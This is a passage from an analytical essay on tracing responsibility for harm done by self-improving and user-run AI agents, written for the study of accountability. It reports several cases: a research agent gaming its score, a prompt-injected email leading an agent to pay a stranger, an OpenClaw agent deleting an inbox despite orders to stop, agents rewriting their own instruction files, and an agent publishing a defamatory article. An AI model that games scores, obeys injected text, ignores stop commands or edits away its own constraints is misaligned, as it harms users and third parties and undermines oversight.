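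A further experiment tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. The team took hyperagents that had practised on papers and robots, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for olympiad mathematics, a task they had never seen. The result scored 0.630, while an untrained meta agent made no progress. Transferring the practised meta agent without its task agent gave almost the same gain. These meta agents had built score histories and a memory for notes. In one run, the meta agent noted that a change had made the paper predictor far too lenient, accepting 94% of papers, and set out stricter criteria for the next version.

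The team doesn't claim to have shown runaway improvement, and progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. A person wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for deciding what to try next, whereas a hyperagent that has run for a while has produced much of that procedure itself. The researchers still choose the tasks, the scoring, the underlying model and the number of rounds, so they are most clearly responsible for those decisions.

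According to the paper, keeping the scoring and the choice of parents fixed helps safety, but letting agents edit these components is a promising direction for later work. In a small trial, the team let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The agents scored 0.491 on average, compared with 0.532 under the handwritten rule, and the difference was not significant.

### When an improvement has several ancestors

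An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine learns only from its own line of descent. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) instead selected two parents at a time and pooled their experience. The pool held each parent's code changes, its attempt at a task it had failed, the logs and the result. Each parent received the whole pool and then produced a child. To keep the pool varied, the selection rule multiplied an agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the tasks it solves differ from those its closest neighbours solve.

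Weng and colleagues also reran the Darwin Gödel Machine's method with the same newer models and the same number of agents. It reached 56.7% on SWE-bench and 68.3% on Polyglot, while the sharing agents reached 71.0% and 88.3%. The best sharing agent on SWE-bench drew on 17 ancestors and had eight of the nine tools that Weng and colleagues counted as important. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent drew on 9 ancestors and had five of those tools. Other agents in its system had discovered the remaining four, but on dead-end branches.

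Sharing helped with repairs too. When the researchers planted a bug in one agent and paired it with a healthy one, the pair needed 1.4 rounds on average to fix it, while an agent working alone needed 5. The experiment tested only whether sharing helps, but a harmful habit could presumably spread through the same pool.

If each agent has one parent, someone who finds a fault can trace it back through the generations to the agent where it first appeared. With a pool, the same search still finds the first agent whose code contains the fault, but the idea behind it may have come from any record that agent had read. This hardly matters for blame in Santa Barbara, where one team ran all the agents, but it would if the furniture shop's agent had learned about refunds from the agents of 16 other shops.

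### The precautions each team took

All three teams ran their agents in isolated environments. Beyond that, their accounts differ:

| Reported precaution | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Group-Evolving Agents (impact statement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted network access | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Time or resource limits | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
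| Human monitoring | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Logs for later review | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

Zhang and colleagues add that they limited the agents to changing their own Python code and never used them for real development work. The Hyperagents team kept the final test tasks away from the agents. Weng and colleagues, who cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as their model, write that setting appropriate boundaries for such systems is essential, but they do not say who should set them.

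For Zhang and colleagues, "human monitoring" meant watching the agents' scores and code changes. They write that the system evaluated each proposed change without human intervention, so nobody had to approve a new agent before it became the parent of others. The system produced 80 agents in two weeks, or about six a day, so a researcher could still have read every change. Reading them all gets harder as the changes grow. In the Santa Barbara experiment, the eight rounds of changes behind the 71.0% score added 9,663 lines of code, or roughly 1,200 a round.

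In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent reached a perfect score by gaming the measure instead of fixing the problem. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, where three of the five authors worked, says the record of changes exposed this quickly. The researchers published the episode, including the code change responsible. They had already hidden the scoring code from the agents because they had found that gaming was more common when the agents could see it. They concede that preventing such attempts needs more work.

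This is a fair example of a team doing its job. It kept a record, somebody read it, and outsiders learned of the failure. But the record only helped because a person knew what a real solution would look like. The search could not distinguish the cheat from a success, and would have favoured the cheating agent as a parent as long as its score was below the maximum.

The Hyperagents team warns that self-improving systems could change much faster than people can audit them, and that its own safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as such systems become more capable. Zhang and colleagues are confident that the Darwin Gödel Machine was never unsafe, but they warn that scaled-up versions could be. Because both teams published these warnings, neither could easily call such a failure unforeseeable.

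The researchers leave much of the remaining work to people they don't name. Zhang and colleagues ask all of society to discuss what counts as safe AI, and suggest that somebody explore adding a component that the agent can't modify and that could halt the rest of it. The Hyperagents team wants people to design benchmarks carefully and refresh them, because a hyperagent will optimise for whatever bias the benchmarks contain. These requests are reasonable, but a team that publishes working code can't assume that anyone will have met them before other people run it.

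### When a stranger runs the code with a stronger model

Anyone can download the *Darwin Gödel Machine* code, but the researchers warn on the repository's front page that it runs "untrusted, model-generated code". They call overtly malicious actions highly unlikely "under our current settings and with the models we use", but say the code might still behave destructively. They also state that anyone using the repository agrees to "acknowledge and accept these risks". The *Hyperagents* code comes with the same warning and a licence that forbids commercial use.

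The reassurance covers only the researchers' setup. Users supply their own access to the language models, and anyone running the code today would almost certainly replace the original models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers' tests show how much that can matter. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench, while the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% without any further search. On Polyglot, the agent's redesign added barely a point with the same model. Users therefore can't tell from the published scores what a new combination of agent and model will do.

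People outside the original research teams have already taken the work further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It also covers Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. By May 2026 somebody had repackaged Hyperagents as an add-on skill, which people may install without ever having seen the researchers' warning. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *hyperagents-self-improving-ai* (2026), an audit of the skill, rated its risk as medium, partly because it runs whatever Python code the model generates.

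Most of the blame for harm should fall on the stranger who chose the model, set the permissions and decided whether to keep the isolation. They have the causal influence, knowledge and freedom that blame usually requires. The researchers lose control of the code once others have copies, but they remain responsible for releasing it with isolation by default, documentation of known failures and an accurate warning. In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues promised default isolation, guardrails and clear documentation of intended use. The setup instructions do include Docker, the isolation software, but the front page has no section on intended use. That page could at least name the models for which the reassurance holds.

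The acceptance clause may settle matters between the researchers and the person who runs the code, but it can't bind a third party, such as someone whose files that person's agent deletes. The company that provides the model is also partly responsible, because it can close the user's account, which the researchers cannot do. If the user has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can cut off their access in this way.

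### Should researchers release such code?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the benefits of release outweigh the risks, because others can study how to make self-improvement controllable and auditable. Some evidence supports this. Weng and colleagues could compare their system with the older method, and anyone can inspect the logs, including the failure that the authors found. Keeping the system secret would also achieve little, because the published algorithm takes up less than a page and a competent programmer could rebuild the system from the paper, probably without some of the safeguards.

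The first argument against release is that nobody can undo it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger coding agents could help people write harmful code. They discourage anyone from running the system without isolation, but a user can ignore that advice. Cost is also less of a barrier than it was, since Weng and colleagues put a full Polyglot run at about $1,500. A public repository also lets people who couldn't program the system from the paper run it by following instructions.

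Releasing the Darwin Gödel Machine seems defensible because it produced coding tools about as good as those already available, and outsiders learned more from the logs than they could have from a summary. That reasoning doesn't automatically extend to a successor that edits its own improvement procedure, works outside coding and carries its skills from one field to another. Releasing such a system needs a new decision, based on the strongest model that a stranger could plausibly plug into it. Researchers could publish the paper and logs first and hold back the code until an outside group has tried it. This would delay replication by some months, and it would be pointless if the paper gave enough detail for anyone to rebuild the system.

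### Who checked the work

Most of the documentation for the Darwin Gödel Machine is in the researchers' own ethics statement. The researchers explain there that the work involved no human subjects or personal data, so it didn't need approval from an institutional review board, the university committee that protects people who take part in research. They are right about the committee's job, but this means the usual university check didn't apply to a project whose main risk was to people outside the experiment.

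The funders included the Vector Institute, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme, Schmidt Futures and Canada's research council for science and engineering. The researchers state that sponsors and employers did not influence the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. This is good for scientific independence, but it also means that the funders didn't act as a safety check on the release, although Sheth and colleagues ask funders, among others, to press researchers about risk.

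ICLR accepted the *Darwin Gödel Machine* paper as a poster for its 2026 conference. Its authors affirmed that they had followed the conference's code of ethics. Reviewers could ask for changes to the paper, but they couldn't have kept the method from anyone, because it had been public since May 2025. They were also busy, with 18,054 reviewers writing 76,139 reviews, or about four each (ICLR, 2026). Acceptance shows that they thought the research worth presenting, but it doesn't show whether the code is safe to run with next year's model.

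Company review is the hardest to assess. Sakana AI writes that the experiments ran under human supervision and that reviews of the changes found only improvements to coding, but doesn't name the reviewers. Meta's page for the Hyperagents paper by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues repeats the paper's sentence about isolation and human oversight. The paper's safety discussion doesn't mention a separate company review of the experiments or of the decision to release the code. Meta may well have held one, but if an agent built on that code harms somebody, the public account doesn't identify anyone at the company who judged the code safe to release.

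## Experiments and formulas for tracing a failure to its contributors

If an agent built on released code harms somebody, an investigator has to find out who made a difference to the outcome and whether any of them was at fault. Researchers have used formulas and experiments to try to identify who made a difference. According to a well-known argument in philosophy, it is sometimes impossible to determine whether any of them was at fault.

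### When nobody could have predicted the machine

We ordinarily hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what the machine does. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that we cannot hold either of them morally responsible or liable when a machine that keeps learning behaves in ways that neither can predict, even in principle. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap that traditional ideas cannot close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a matter of degree, in which the less people can control a technology or intervene in it, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible.

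The strongest reply to Matthias starts with an option he passes over quickly, giving up the machines. People control the decision to run a machine even if they can't control its later behaviour. A shop owner who can't predict an agent can still keep it away from the till, and knowing that it is unpredictable is already a reason for caution.

An example from the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, supports this reply, although they use it for another purpose. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and nine hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. Only one marksman causes the death, but each took a one-in-ten chance of causing it. Chockler and Halpern therefore give each a degree of blame of 1/10, so the marksmen's ignorance spreads the blame among them without removing it.

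Another of their examples concerns a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero if judged by what the doctor knew, but high if judged by what the doctor would have known after reading the literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. Some apparent responsibility gaps likewise exist only because someone didn't gather the information available to them.

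Philosophers have since divided the responsibility gap into four gaps, concerning culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability. Even if a software firm does not deserve blame for its agent's refunds, it might still owe the unpaid supplier an explanation and have a duty to prevent the same failure from happening again.

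These replies shrink the gap but don't close it. Accepting the risk of some foolish refunds doesn't mean a shop owner accepted every other harm the agent might do. If nobody could have foreseen even the type of harm, and running the agent was a reasonable choice, perhaps nobody is to blame. An employee whose manager insists on the agent has little choice about using it. Matthias's claim about liability is weaker than his claim about blame, since a law can make somebody pay without finding them at fault.

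### Two ways to calculate a share

Suppose the shop's agent reads an email telling it to send €100 to a stranger. The agent sends the money if the model obeys untrusted text and either a faulty add-on skips the approval step or the user has given the agent standing permission to pay without approval. In this case, all three conditions hold, and the shop loses €100.

Chockler and Halpern score each contributor by how close they came to making the difference alone:

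$$\text{degree of responsibility}=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this contributor's act became decisive. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is already decisive and scores 1. Anyone who did not contribute to the outcome scores 0.

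In the refund example, the model's maker scores 1, because the money would have stayed if the model had ignored the email. Repairing the add-on alone would have changed nothing, since the user's permission was enough. The repair would have mattered only if the user had also withheld permission. That is one additional change, so the add-on's maker scores 1/2. The user scores 1/2 by the same reasoning.

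The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a different method for dividing the gains from cooperation, and it can also divide a loss. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ contributors and $v(S)$ the harm that occurs when only the conditions supplied by group $S$ hold. Contributor $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The formula averages how much harm each contributor adds when the contributors join one at a time, across every possible order.

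| Order of joining | Model's maker adds | Add-on's maker adds | User adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, add-on, user | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Model, user, add-on | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Add-on, model, user | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Add-on, user, model | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| User, model, add-on | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| User, add-on, model | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **66.7** | **16.7** | **16.7** |

The results differ because the formulas measure different things. Chockler and Halpern start from what happened and measure how far each contributor was from being decisive. Their scores aren't shares of a total, so they can add up to 2, as they do here, while Shapley's shares always add up to the whole loss. Rescaled to add up to 100, Chockler and Halpern's scores are 50, 25 and 25, which still differ from Shapley's because their formula considers only the nearest situation in which a contributor is decisive, while Shapley's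 counts how often the contributor is decisive across all the orders.

Both formulas give odd results when there are more faults than were needed to cause the failure. With no standing permission, the add-on's maker would score 1 and have a Shapley share of €50. The permission cuts this to 1/2 and €16.67, and another route to payment would cut it to 1/3 and €8.33, although the add-on is just as faulty each time. Shapley shares also depend on who counts as one contributor. A single firm that both made the add-on and set the permission would have a share of €50. If it split those jobs between two subsidiaries, the two would have €33.33 in total.

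Neither formula measures fault. The figures would be the same if the model's maker had published a clear warning, the add-on's maker had ignored six bug reports and the user had left a default setting unchanged. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, though they acknowledge that moral judgments seem to need both.

They do bring in knowledge through their degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person should expect to bear, averaged over the situations $s$ that they considered possible before acting:

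$$\text{degree of blame}=\sum_s \Pr(s)\times(\text{degree of responsibility in } s)$$

Suppose the user trusted the add-on and saw a 10% chance that the model would obey a stranger's email, in which case the permission would be decisive. The user's degree of blame is then 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If a warning beside the setting put the chance at 60%, a lawyer could argue that the user should have known this, which would raise the figure to 0.6. The formula doesn't specify whether to use the beliefs the user held or the ones they should have held, so people who disagree about fault would still have to argue about that.

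Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility partly matches people's intuitions. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments, including a triangle-counting game, in which the measure was better than two rival models at predicting how people assigned responsibility within groups. These results don't establish whether people's judgments are fair.

### Finding the decisive step in a log

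Both formulas start from a known rule for when the harm occurs. With a real agent, somebody has to discover that rule, usually from a log of what the agent did.

In 2025, researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and elsewhere released Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different jobs pass work to one another. People designed the system used in 58 of the runs, and a program assembled the systems used in the other 126. Experts read the logs and agreed on which agent was responsible for each failure and which step was decisive, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

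The researchers then asked language models to find both, using three methods. A model read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, list results for these methods next to their own:

| Correct answers (%) | Hand-designed: agent | Hand-designed: step | Assembled by program: agent | Assembled by program: step |
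|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| One step at a time | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Repeated halving | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

On the systems that a program had assembled, all three original methods found the decisive step less often than random guessing did.

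*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) seems to have the best 2026 result for all 184 runs together, identifying the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches it on agents and reaches 50.0% on steps. In *DeFA*, a model maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, picks out suspicious steps and follows their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked one of the films at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method correctly picked step 16. Newer models account for some of the progress, since the old halving method reached 64.1% for agents and 37.5% for steps on the same runs with a 2026 model, Qwen3.8-Max.

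The best version's answer is within three steps of the right one 71.7% of the time, which is already useful to an engineer deciding where to start looking. But a step that close to the right one may belong to a different agent, supplied by a different company. Even the best method names the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the failures, which is far too often for deciding who should pay.

Looking for a decisive step also affects who gets blamed. A decisive step is one with $k=0$, so in the refund example an investigator would name only the model's maker, because correcting either the add-on or the permission alone would not have saved the money. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several reasonable attributions, whereas Who&When accepts only one. Who&When's answer key also relies on experts' judgment that a correction would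 have worked, since they did not re-run the corrected systems to check.

### Planted errors and real ones

*Who&When Pro* (ICML 2026) inserted errors deliberately to get more certain labels for where failures began. It replayed a successful run exactly up to some step, inserted an error and let the run continue. This produced 12,326 failures with a known origin.

Scores on failures with planted errors are much higher. Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3% of 300 sampled failures, and *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 90.9% of 6,257. However, when Duan and colleagues trained and tested the same method on 218 failures that agents had made on their own, it found the right step in only 27.1%. Those runs had about 27 candidate steps each, compared with six for the planted errors, so their length probably explains part of the drop.

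Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found another likely reason. In runs by an agent that plays text games, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. Two models trained on these runs scored nearly perfectly. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the scores of three models without this training fell by at most nine. The trained models had learned a quirk of the test, and in a real case they could confidently blame the wrong party.

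Failures in realistic work are harder to trace. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. More capable models have come out since, but larger models did no better in this study. Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model for the task, and it did better than all six, so better tools seem possible.

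They also found runs that failed without any single decisive mistake. Other runs passed their tests but did damage along the way, including one in which an agent deleted the only copy of a long experiment to free disk space. Someone who investigates only failed tasks would miss that case, as well as the shop's refunds, because the customer ratings were going up.

Some faults leave no trace in the log. When a model uses a tool, its instruction may pass through several pieces of software, any of which can alter it. The log records what the model wrote but not what each piece received. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) describes tests in which a model judged 102 failures from their logs and attributed 97 to the language model. The results of a method that also checked the software in between were much closer to human reviewers' judgments. A shop that relied on the log alone could therefore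 blame the laboratory for a fault in someone else's add-on.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends checking the test and the surrounding software before blaming the agent. It allows automatic labels for sorting minor failures, but requires a named person to decide when the result assigns responsibility to an organisation. That seems right given the current accuracy of automatic labels, provided the person can examine evidence beyond the log.

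### Running it again

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished log. Suppose a note in the agent's memory says "always keep customers happy", and the agent then makes a bad refund. The note may have caused the refund, or the agent may have been about to make it anyway. To find out, an investigator should run the agent twice from its state just before the refund, once with only the note changed and once with nothing changed, and compare the results.

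The restored agent must match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states from a benchmark whose tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a failure rate of 5%, and in 20 at a failure rate of 20%. The copies always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have thought the method reliable. The saved state had omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, all 24 states matched.

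The differences never changed the final grade in this experiment, and nobody has measured how much they matter when a language model is in control. Still, they show how easily an investigator can omit something. A company that rents a model over the internet may also be unable to repeat a run exactly, in which case it must compare many runs.

Suppose 100 restored runs with the original note lead to 40 bad refunds, and 100 without it lead to 10. If chance alone doesn't explain the difference, the note raised the risk from 10% to 40%. Removing it would have prevented at least 30 of every 40 bad refunds, or 75%. That is strong evidence that the note was dangerous, but the refund under investigation might still have happened without it.

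### Recording who accepts a change

Because reconstruction is uncertain, it helps to record who is taking responsibility for a change before anyone adopts it. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a way to do this in open-source projects, where volunteer maintainers increasingly have to review code written by strangers' agents. In July 2026 they reported an audit of 50 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some projects had instructions for AI agents or scattered rules about AI, but none had a project-wide system specifying what evidence a contributor must supply and who must check it.

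They propose keeping a file called an Agent Governance Manifest alongside the project's code. The file sorts parts of the project by risk. In their prototype, changes to documentation are low risk, while changes to login code or to outside software the project relies on are critical. The riskier the change, the more evidence the contributor must supply, such as test results and known limitations. For high-risk changes, a human contributor may also have to confirm that they have inspected the evidence and accept responsibility for it. An agent can prepare the paperwork, but a maintainer decides whether to accept the change.

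Fifteen people reviewed sample contributions with and without these materials. They identified the correct risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the materials and 15 of 37 without. They rated the support they received 6.14 out of 7 with the materials and 3.27 without. In a separate trial, another 15 people prepared 45 contributions with an agent's help. All 45 contained correct risk and accountability information, and 41 passed a strict format check.

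These results show that people can find the information when somebody has written it down in a standard place, but not that the risk levels were right or that maintainers accepted code with fewer faults. A tired contributor could confirm the evidence without reading it. The record would still help after an accident, because it would name the person who vouched for the change and list the tests that person had seen. Gao and colleagues leave the agent's private reasoning and the contributor's prompts out of the record to protect contributors' privacy.

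A self-modifying agent doesn't fit this procedure well because it may change itself without submitting anything to a reviewer. The shop could require a person to approve each new memory entry that affects payments, or have one person sign the rule that lets the agent make such entries by itself. Signing the rule approves future changes that the signer hasn't seen, so the range of changes it allows needs to be narrow.

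### Investigating a system that keeps changing

If an agent can rewrite itself, investigators can use a complete log that the agent can't edit to establish which version was running, what it recorded before acting, and who had approved its permissions. That is often enough to identify a person who skipped a precaution. Investigators need other evidence to determine whether the precaution would have prevented the harm and what a reasonable person in that job should have known.

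Re-runs can test whether the precaution would have worked, but only if somebody has kept the version of the agent that did the harm. The investigator needs its code, memory and tools, the same underlying model, and a copy of the accounts and files it could reach. In the furniture shop example, these belong to at least three organisations, and the laboratory may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone asks for it. The investigator also can't return customers who answered the agent's messages to their earlier state.

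The investigator must also decide how far back to go. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that correcting an earlier error in the history an agent sees, without undoing the damage it did to the agent's surroundings, creates a situation that could never have arisen. The damage can be large. In an experiment they cite, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each began with a clean copy of the program, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. To measure the whole effect of an old error, the investigator has to return to a point before it and rerun everything that followed.

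An open-ended system will probably develop differently each time, even without the suspected fault, so one repeat proves little. At $22,000 each, the price of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, 20 repeats with the fault and 20 without it would cost $880,000, and would show only how much the fault raises the risk of failure on average. Costs are falling, but few small suppliers could pay even a tenth of that to prove that someone's agent made them lose an invoice payment.

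Tracing a failure therefore depends largely on what the developer and deployer save before anything seems wrong. If they keep each version and its approvals, it is practical for an outsider to test some explanations. Without any records, it may be impossible to prove what caused the harm, although it is easy to prove who decided not to keep them.

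## OpenClaw: agents that users run and that rewrite their own instructions

Private individuals who run their own AI agents are now among those who would have to keep such records. OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Users run it on their own machine or a rented one and give it orders through a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It spread quickly in early 2026, at first under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. The United Nations University (UNU) quotes an investor who credits the programmer Peter Steinberger with building it almost alone, with the help of AI agents. The non-profit OpenClaw Foundation now develops it, according to OpenClaw's project page.

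### Who supplies each part

Like SE-Agent, an OpenClaw agent changes while its language model stays the same. It keeps its instructions and memories in ordinary text files, which it can edit. The most important is SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality and values. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's guide to its own agents, explains that the program loads this file at the start of every session. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, an owner describes an agent with seven such files, all of which it updates by itself, and a timer that lets it act without being asked. The file about the owner contained a decision-making rule that the owner had never dictated.

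An agent gains new abilities through skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with a script attached. *Agents Unleashed* reports that dozens of skills come with the program. Users can get others from ClawHub, a public registry that anyone can upload to.

| Part | Who supplies it | Who can change it after installation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A company that hosts it, or the maker of an open-weight model | The host, by updating or withdrawing it; the user, by switching to another |
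| Framework (the OpenClaw program) | The OpenClaw project | The project, through updates; the user, because the code is open |
| Skills | The project and strangers | Their authors, through new versions; the user; the agent, which can add or write skills |
| Skill registry (ClawHub) | The OpenClaw project | The project, which decides what to list and how to check it |
| Computer, accounts and permissions | The user | The user; sometimes the agent, if its permissions are broad enough |
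| Instruction and memory files | The project supplies templates and the user fills them in | The user, the agent and some skills |

A user may not know which skills their agent has. *VeriGrey* (2026), a study of agent security, found that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub let agents search for and install other skills as needed.

An OpenClaw user assembles the agent from its parts, and nobody sells the result as a finished product. The user is therefore doing part of a developer's job, usually without a developer's training. In the furniture shop example, a software firm put the parts together and tested them on release day.

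### The deleted inbox

Even users with relevant training may not be able to run an agent safely. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (her account is reproduced on a programmer's blog, Willison, 2026). The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens the record of a long session to fit what the model can process at once. Yue says compaction removed her instruction to wait. The agent then started deleting every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

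Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., Yue sent the agent three messages from her phone ordering it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it there. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had deleted her entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

| Contributor | What they did | What they could have known | What could have prevented the loss |
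|---|---|---|---|
| Yue | Gave the agent access to her real inbox after weeks of trials on a test one | That a request in a chat doesn't lock anything | Withholding permission to delete; a backup |
| OpenClaw's developers | Built a compaction step that could drop a safety condition, and a chat link that didn't stop the job | That long tasks would trigger compaction | Storing such conditions separately; asking for approval in code; a stop command that always works |
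| The model's maker | Supplied a model that deleted emails in bulk without asking | That agents often work from shortened records | Training the model to check before deleting in bulk |

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", which seems too harsh. She had tested the agent for weeks and set a clear condition. She says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its files. Her error was to let the agent delete emails when she only wanted suggestions. The developers were responsible for its failure to stop, since a user shouldn't have to find out during an emergency that she can only stop the agent from another room.

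This division of blame depends on Yue's explanation that compaction removed the condition. According to CoClaw, a site that analysed the case, nobody has independently confirmed this. CoClaw also notes that OpenClaw already treated stopping an agent and approving its actions as separate problems, which makes it harder for the developers to say they hadn't thought of either.

According to 3DTested, the agent afterwards edited its own long-term memory file, whose contents survive compaction. This may have helped, but the agent can edit that file again. Some commenters suggested using a second OpenClaw agent to monitor the first, but the user would then have to supervise both.

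### Two weeks of unnoticed changes

An agent can also depart from its user's wishes by adding instructions of its own. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly job to add new behavioural instructions to its SOUL.md file. The change in its behaviour went unnoticed for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues took the case from CrewClaw's guide to agent permissions, and they don't identify the user, quote the added instructions or mention any harm or repair. The case shows that such drift can happen, but not how often it happens or how much it matters.

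Other evidence makes the story believable. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the default SOUL.md contains instructions for the agent to modify it. A customised copy he published includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change, but that request is only another line of text, so it can fail the same way Yue's condition did.

Skills can lead to the same result. In February, ClawHub (2026) scanned a skill that permanently edits SOUL.md and suggests a daily scheduled job. It rated the skill benign with high confidence, but advised users to confirm that they wanted both. In its scan of another skill, *Openclaw Soul*, ClawHub warned that the agent might keep changing its behaviour without the user reviewing every change, and recommended supervised modes. ClawHub therefore knew about this risk and disclosed it, but left the decision to whoever read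 the warning.

The user in CrewClaw's story could have found the additions on the first morning by comparing the file with the previous day's copy. Live in the Future's *One AI Agent Rewrote Its Own Personality 12 Times in a Month* describes how an agent called Hazel compared versions of its own file and found that it had made 12 of the 14 edits in 30 days. The figures come from a forum post by the agent, so they are weak evidence about drift, but the method is sound and takes almost no effort.

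It would be fairer to expect the developers to provide that check. They could write it once and have every agent show its user any change to SOUL.md before the change takes effect. Without it, hundreds of thousands of people each have to think of the check themselves. If the feature existed, a user who switched it off would have a much weaker excuse.

### The article about Scott Shambaugh

A rewritten instruction file may also have contributed to an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had never used OpenClaw. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had sent the project so many poor contributions that it began requiring a human to show that they understood any new code. In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement in response to a request that, as Willison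 notes, was labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for tasks suited to newcomers. Shambaugh closed the contribution under the project's policy.

The agent responded with an article of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and insecurity. It had searched the internet for personal information about him, and it presented invented details as facts. Shambaugh later reconstructed the agent's activity and found that it had published the article eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work. The agent then apologised, but the article stayed up and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

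Six days after the article, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. They had told the agent to find projects, submit code, answer comments and write a blog, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they did not order the article or read it before publication. After the complaints, they told the agent to act more professionally.

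The agent's SOUL.md contained the description "scientific programming God" and instructions to stand its ground and champion free speech. The operator didn't know when those two instructions were added, so the agent may have written them. The file also had a rule against obnoxious behaviour. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human only pretended to be an agent. These are his own estimates, and he was the article's target. But a person should answer for the article in all three cases, for negligence in the first and for an intentional attack in the others.

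| Contributor | What they did | What they could have known | What they could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Let the agent publish unread posts and left it running for six days afterwards | What was in SOUL.md, and that nobody was reviewing the posts | The article, by reading it first; further harm, by stopping the agent |
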